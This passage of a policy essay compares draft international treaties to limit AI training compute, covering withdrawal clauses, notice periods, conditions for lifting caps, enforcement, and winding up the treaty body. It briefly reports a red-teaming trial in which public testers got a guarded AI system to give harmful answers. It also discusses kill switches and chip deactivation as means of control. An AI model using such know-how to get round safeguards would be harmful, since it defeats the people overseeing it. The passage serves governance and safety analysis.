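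The duty to remove chips also does not cover clusters of 16 chips or fewer. Members may not combine such clusters to get around the rules, but that ban ends for a state when it leaves. A former member with 1,000 such clusters could then combine their 16,000 chips. On the earlier figures, those chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than two days and 10^26 in about six months. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once members have registered their clusters, but a state planning to leave would have a reason to keep some.

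The clause works best when a smaller member leaves, because the United States and China are then both on the other side. The treaty doesn't take away a state's council seat when it gives notice. If China gave notice, it could spend the year vetoing every proposed destination for its own chips and any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, since both need consensus. Council members fund the agency's regular budget, so the agency would also lose one of its two funders. A rule that a state loses its vote on its own exit as soon as it gives notice would prevent these vetoes, and a reserve fund would help replace the lost money.

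Scher and colleagues mention stronger options but leave them out of Article XV because they wanted to stick to minimal deterrence. Under these options, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, make all new chips depend on continuing approval from several governments, or put key infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it. But Article VII lists remote deactivation among the methods inspectors might use to check chips, so the technical body could introduce a kill switch later without an amendment, unless a council member vetoed it.

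### Twelve months or four

Scher and colleagues describe twelve months as ample time to carry out the exit duties, but they do not derive the figure from a calculation. A state with five million chips would have to remove or destroy about 13,700 a day to finish in that time. When the treaty takes effect, members get only 120 days to find their chip clusters and gather them in declared sites. However, large data centres can stay where they are at that stage, and emptying them on exit would be a much bigger job.

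Finke's four-month period addresses a different problem, because it matches the shortest time an outsider with enough chips would need to build a data centre.

Suppose the outsider takes four months to build a data centre and one month to train a model. If members already have data centres and give notice on the day construction starts, a four-month notice period lets them finish their own training run at the same time as the outsider. With a twelve-month notice period, they finish in month thirteen, eight months after the outsider.

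The two figures therefore measure different things. Twelve months is the time allowed for disarming a member that leaves, while four months is the time in which an outsider might catch up. They conflict because each proposal uses a single withdrawal clause for every reason a member might leave.

The numbers reflect a disagreement about what members should do when an outsider gets close. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably stop the outsider's growth, and so wants them to be able to match it. Scher and colleagues would have members deny the outsider chips and, as a last resort, destroy its data centres. They would see little point in matching it, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be catastrophic whoever builds it.

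Founders who share Finke's worry could still avoid a short notice period by writing two clauses. One would require a member leaving alone to give twelve months' notice and disarm, and the other would let all members together raise the cap quickly if an outsider came close.

The treaty by Scher and colleagues already has such a mechanism. The head of the technical body may change the training limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The text also allows the head to raise the limit, although Scher and colleagues surely had reductions in mind. One council member could still block an increase beyond thirty days, and the others might then leave anyway. But a joint increase would keep the inspections going, whereas separate withdrawals could leave members racing each other as well as the outsider.

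### Deciding when the limits can loosen

Most agreements give more detail on members leaving early than on how to tell when the agreement has achieved its purpose. In Finke's terms, a relaxation condition is one that, once met, raises the training cap. A termination condition ends the agreement altogether, although raising the cap far enough has the same effect.

Finke rates seven possible conditions on four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real risk even when companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it, followed by sovereignty (how free a state remains to change its mind), verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, accuracy would matter less to them.

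Finke gives ratings but no totals. The totals in the last two columns below are illustrative and count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The weighted total multiplies accuracy by 4, sovereignty by 3, verifiability by 2 and precedent by 1.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Weighted total | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 | 8 |
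| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 | 9 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 | 7 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 | 8 |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 | 7 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 | 8 |
| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium | – | – |

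Progress in preparedness ranks first if accuracy counts most, but a fixed time limit ranks first if all four criteria count equally. The ratings are also rough. For example, Finke's discussion describes the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low, but the published table lists it as medium.

Preparedness covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects. It is hard to measure. States could ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the limits. But a government that worried mainly about unemployment might reject the answer of a council that worried mainly about extinction.

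Narrower tests are easier to check, but a system can pass one and still be unsafe. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a training cap had depended on the first trial, members would have raised the cap too early.

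Counting incidents has a similar weakness, because someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. One database that Finke cites attributed 211 of the 370 AI-related incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. A year with few incidents under a cap is also weak evidence of what would happen without one, so rating the accuracy of this measure "medium" seems generous.

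If ending the limits depended on a global AI project, any state whose participation was necessary to meet that condition could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

Finke recommends starting the limits at once and agreeing later on the conditions for relaxing them. Members would set up an organization to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

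Finke's model is the protection of the ozone layer. States first agreed in 1985 to do research, then accepted binding limits on harmful chemicals two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops so much faster, Finke would set the limits first and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

The weak point of Finke's recommendation is that the agreement ends if members can't agree on anything, so a state that wants the limits gone need only reject every proposal. Finke suggests that, if unanimity looks unlikely, a chosen group of members could decide instead. The founders could also keep the limits in force until members agree on something else, but then a state that likes the limits could block every proposal. The better default depends on whether the founders worry more about the agreement ending too early or never ending.

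A fixed cap on training operations would also loosen considerably over five years if members did not restrict research, even if no one decided to loosen it. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given result fall by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a training run at the cap could after five years achieve what would have taken 243 (3^5) times as many operations at the start.

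Scher and colleagues expect a halt that might last decades. They suggest ending it once researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods work, and once strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project are in place. None of this is in the treaty itself, which would require a consensus of the council to lift the limits. Miotti's draft would instead let a future agency lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and use the banned systems safely. No single country could veto that decision, but the agency would be judging its own research.

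### An interim treaty for a joint project

MacAskill describes the Forethought proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Its treaty text has no clause on withdrawal or on winding up the organization. It also omits the shared kill switches and the split key to the model weights, which appear only in the proposal that precedes it. If states signed the text as it stands, no article would entitle a founder to a switch or a part of the key.

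Without a withdrawal clause, the uncertain default rules of the Vienna Convention would apply. The draft does suggest how the project would treat a former member, because it sorts countries outside the project into two groups. Countries are in good standing if they have neither attacked members nor tried to train a model above 10^27 operations without permission. They receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in the other group are cut off from all AI-related trade.

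A state that left quietly would therefore keep some benefits, but it would lose its vote and its right to buy the most advanced chips. The draft does not settle what would happen to the money the state had invested. The project owns the models, so the state would have no legal claim to them.

These incentives might well keep a small member from leaving, or at least from exceeding the cap. They would do less to restrain the United States, because it would host half of the project's computing power.

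The United States would also have great influence over any change to the treaty, including new rules on leaving. It would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders together would hold 15%, and the rest would be for other countries and investors. The treaty text requires two-thirds of the votes for an amendment, so the United States could pass one with another 14.7% and no support from the other founders. The preceding proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the treaty text omits this safeguard.

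Companies may buy some of the remaining 23% of the shares, but they get no votes. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares were counted, the United States would hold 52 of the other 77 percentage points, or about 67.5% of the vote, and could amend the treaty alone. The safeguard for founders therefore needs to be in the treaty itself.

MacAskill's proposed treaty is meant to be temporary. States must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Unlike the interim agreement for Intelsat, on which it is modelled, the treaty does not require anyone to call a conference. It also leaves open whether the interim terms continue if the talks fail.

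Five years after AGI may also be too late a deadline for members to renegotiate who controls the project, which is meant to go on to build superintelligence and might already have done so by then. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, and states that benefited from the interim terms would have a reason to dispute its finding. Counting the deadline from the day the treaty takes effect would avoid that dispute.

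### Whether states would accept the terms and keep them

The most obvious objection to Article XV is that no great power would sign it. The United States and China have only begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Both steps fall far short of handing over data centres to a rival's satisfaction.

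Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. They have in mind leaders who have come to fear superintelligence, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a gradual path in which the two countries first share limited information, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Countries would also have a material reason to join, because members could keep using AI chips under supervision while outsiders could not buy them.

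This is a better argument for joining than for accepting the exit terms. The chips a departing state would give up also run the AI services its hospitals, banks and companies use. Helfer's argument about exit clauses suggests that a government unsure about the treaty may refuse to sign if leaving would mean losing those services. A milder rule could let the departing state keep enough chips to run existing models for as long as it admits inspectors, much as inspectors stayed at Pakistan's Canadian reactor. This would be less safe than removing the chips, but more states might accept it and comply.

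A state that has decided to leave may also ignore its exit duties. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, since sanctions did not stop North Korea. They propose making the consequences clear in advance and gathering chips in a few declared places, where other states can watch and, if necessary, disable them.

That might work against a state without nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres is much harder to believe, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

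The founders could at least make a refusal visible early by requiring a departing member to give up a quarter of its clusters every three months. The other members would then know by month three, rather than month twelve, whether it meant to comply.

The threat of force could also encourage a state to hide chips before it gives notice. The loss of inspections in Iran after the bombing of its nuclear sites somewhat supports this worry.

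Scher and colleagues reply that states will use force against threats of this kind whether or not a treaty mentions it, so it is better to have rules. A member accused of a breach first has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Except in an emergency, members should try sanctions and similar measures before using force. A state that attacks must publicly explain its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. The council reviews the attack.

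These rules should reassure a member that is complying. But any single member may use force on evidence it considers credible, and the council's review comes too late for a country whose data centre has already been destroyed. Yet a short-notice inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China. The treaty could therefore allow either country to attack a site that the other had prevented it from inspecting. It would make more sense to let an inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and to allow force only after a state has refused an inspection.

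### Planning the end of the body

None of the proposals contains a procedure for closing the body it would create. The table sets one out for four kinds of ending, with the steps numbered in order. "Draft" marks a step that appears in at least one of the proposals, and "inferred" marks one based on the historical cases or the reasoning below.

| | Success | Expiry | Replacement | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
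| **Limits** | 1. Raise them in steps (draft) | 3. End on a fixed date (draft) | 3. Keep each member under the old limits until the new ones bind it (inferred) | 4. Fall back to advance notice of large training runs (inferred) |
| **Inspections** | 2. Continue after the last increase (inferred) | 4. Continue for six months more (inferred) | 2. Old and new inspectors work together (inferred) | 3. Continue wherever the host allows (inferred) |
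| **Shared assets** | 5. Sell or transfer (inferred) | 5. Transfer (inferred) | 2. Switch off shared chips and lock the weights (inferred) |
| **Records** | 4. Pass to the successor (inferred) | 2. Exchange final chip counts (inferred) | 4. Pass to the successor (inferred) | 1. Send to a custodian under seal (inferred) |
| **Successor** | 3. A monitored global project (draft) | 1. Decide on renewal a year ahead (renewal in draft, timing inferred) | 1. Starts before the old body closes (inferred) | 5. A small office or hotline (inferred) |

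**Success.** Members cannot undo a relaxation of the cap, because lowering it again would not delete the models trained in the meantime. If they raised the cap tenfold at a time, going from 10^24 to 10^27 operations would take three steps. Article XIII of the treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits need to change. The body could finish testing the models from one step before the council approved the next.

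Inspections should continue for some years after the limits end, in case a danger appears late. Under the same treaty, monitoring of a chip factory ends once the factory has closed or changed its use to the technical body's satisfaction. The INF Treaty was more cautious and allowed inspections at former missile production sites for thirteen years. There would be little property to divide, because companies would still own their chips and the agency would own mainly its equipment and offices.

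Either council member could refuse to accept that the agreement had succeeded, perhaps because it benefited from the halt. The other might then withdraw, and the agreement would end in a dispute even though it had achieved its purpose. The founders could reduce that risk by having the cap rise automatically once agreed tests are passed, unless the council votes to block the increase.

If members decided on renewal a year before the agreement expired, they would know earlier whether they needed to prepare for its end, though the lapse of New START suggests that an early decision would not guarantee agreement. If they decided against renewal, each should know how many chips the others had on the last day.

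Keeping inspectors in place for another six months would let members see whether anyone had started a large training run. By the earlier figures, such a run takes about a month with 100,000 chips, so a government that saw none for two or three months would have some reason to hold back too. The original agreement has to include this extension, because a state planning to race would not consent to it at the end.

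Scher and colleagues point out that a treaty of unlimited duration can end when a better one replaces it. The 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization kept the rules of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and replaced the institutions around them. A successor to an AI agreement could likewise keep the cap and the register of chips but change who runs the inspections.

Some members will probably ratify the new treaty later than others. If the old treaty ended on the day the new one took effect, the latecomers would be bound by neither until they ratified. Each state should therefore stay under the old limits until it joins the new treaty or completes an ordinary withdrawal. This rule would prevent a gap like the one between CoCom and its successor. MacAskill's interim treaty would need such a rule, and so would Finke's first phase if a new body took over in the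 second.

Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. No article covers what happens to the agency if they abandon the agreement. The council has only two states, so if one left, the other would have sole charge of inspection records on every member, and few of the remaining members would accept that.

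The agency would therefore have to send the records to the custodian first, while both powers were still members and the staff were still paid. In a joint project, shutting down the shared chips and locking the weights would be nearly as urgent. Members could use MacAskill's switches and split key for this.

Members of a failing agreement could then fall back on measures weaker than a cap instead of letting it collapse completely. Scher and colleagues describe a path to an agreement that includes several such measures before any limits, such as secure lines between officials, confidential yearly reports on powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Even a duty only to announce training runs might prevent some of the guessing that followed Japan's exit from the naval treaties, as long as intelligence agencies could check the largest runs.

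These emergency steps should not depend on a vote, because the members whose quarrel caused the failure would be voting. The founding agreement could have the steps start when a council member gives notice, or when the agency has been unable to carry out inspections for a set number of weeks. If the quarrel is settled, the custodian can return the records and the members can unlock the weights, so a false alarm would waste some time and money but would not destroy the agency.
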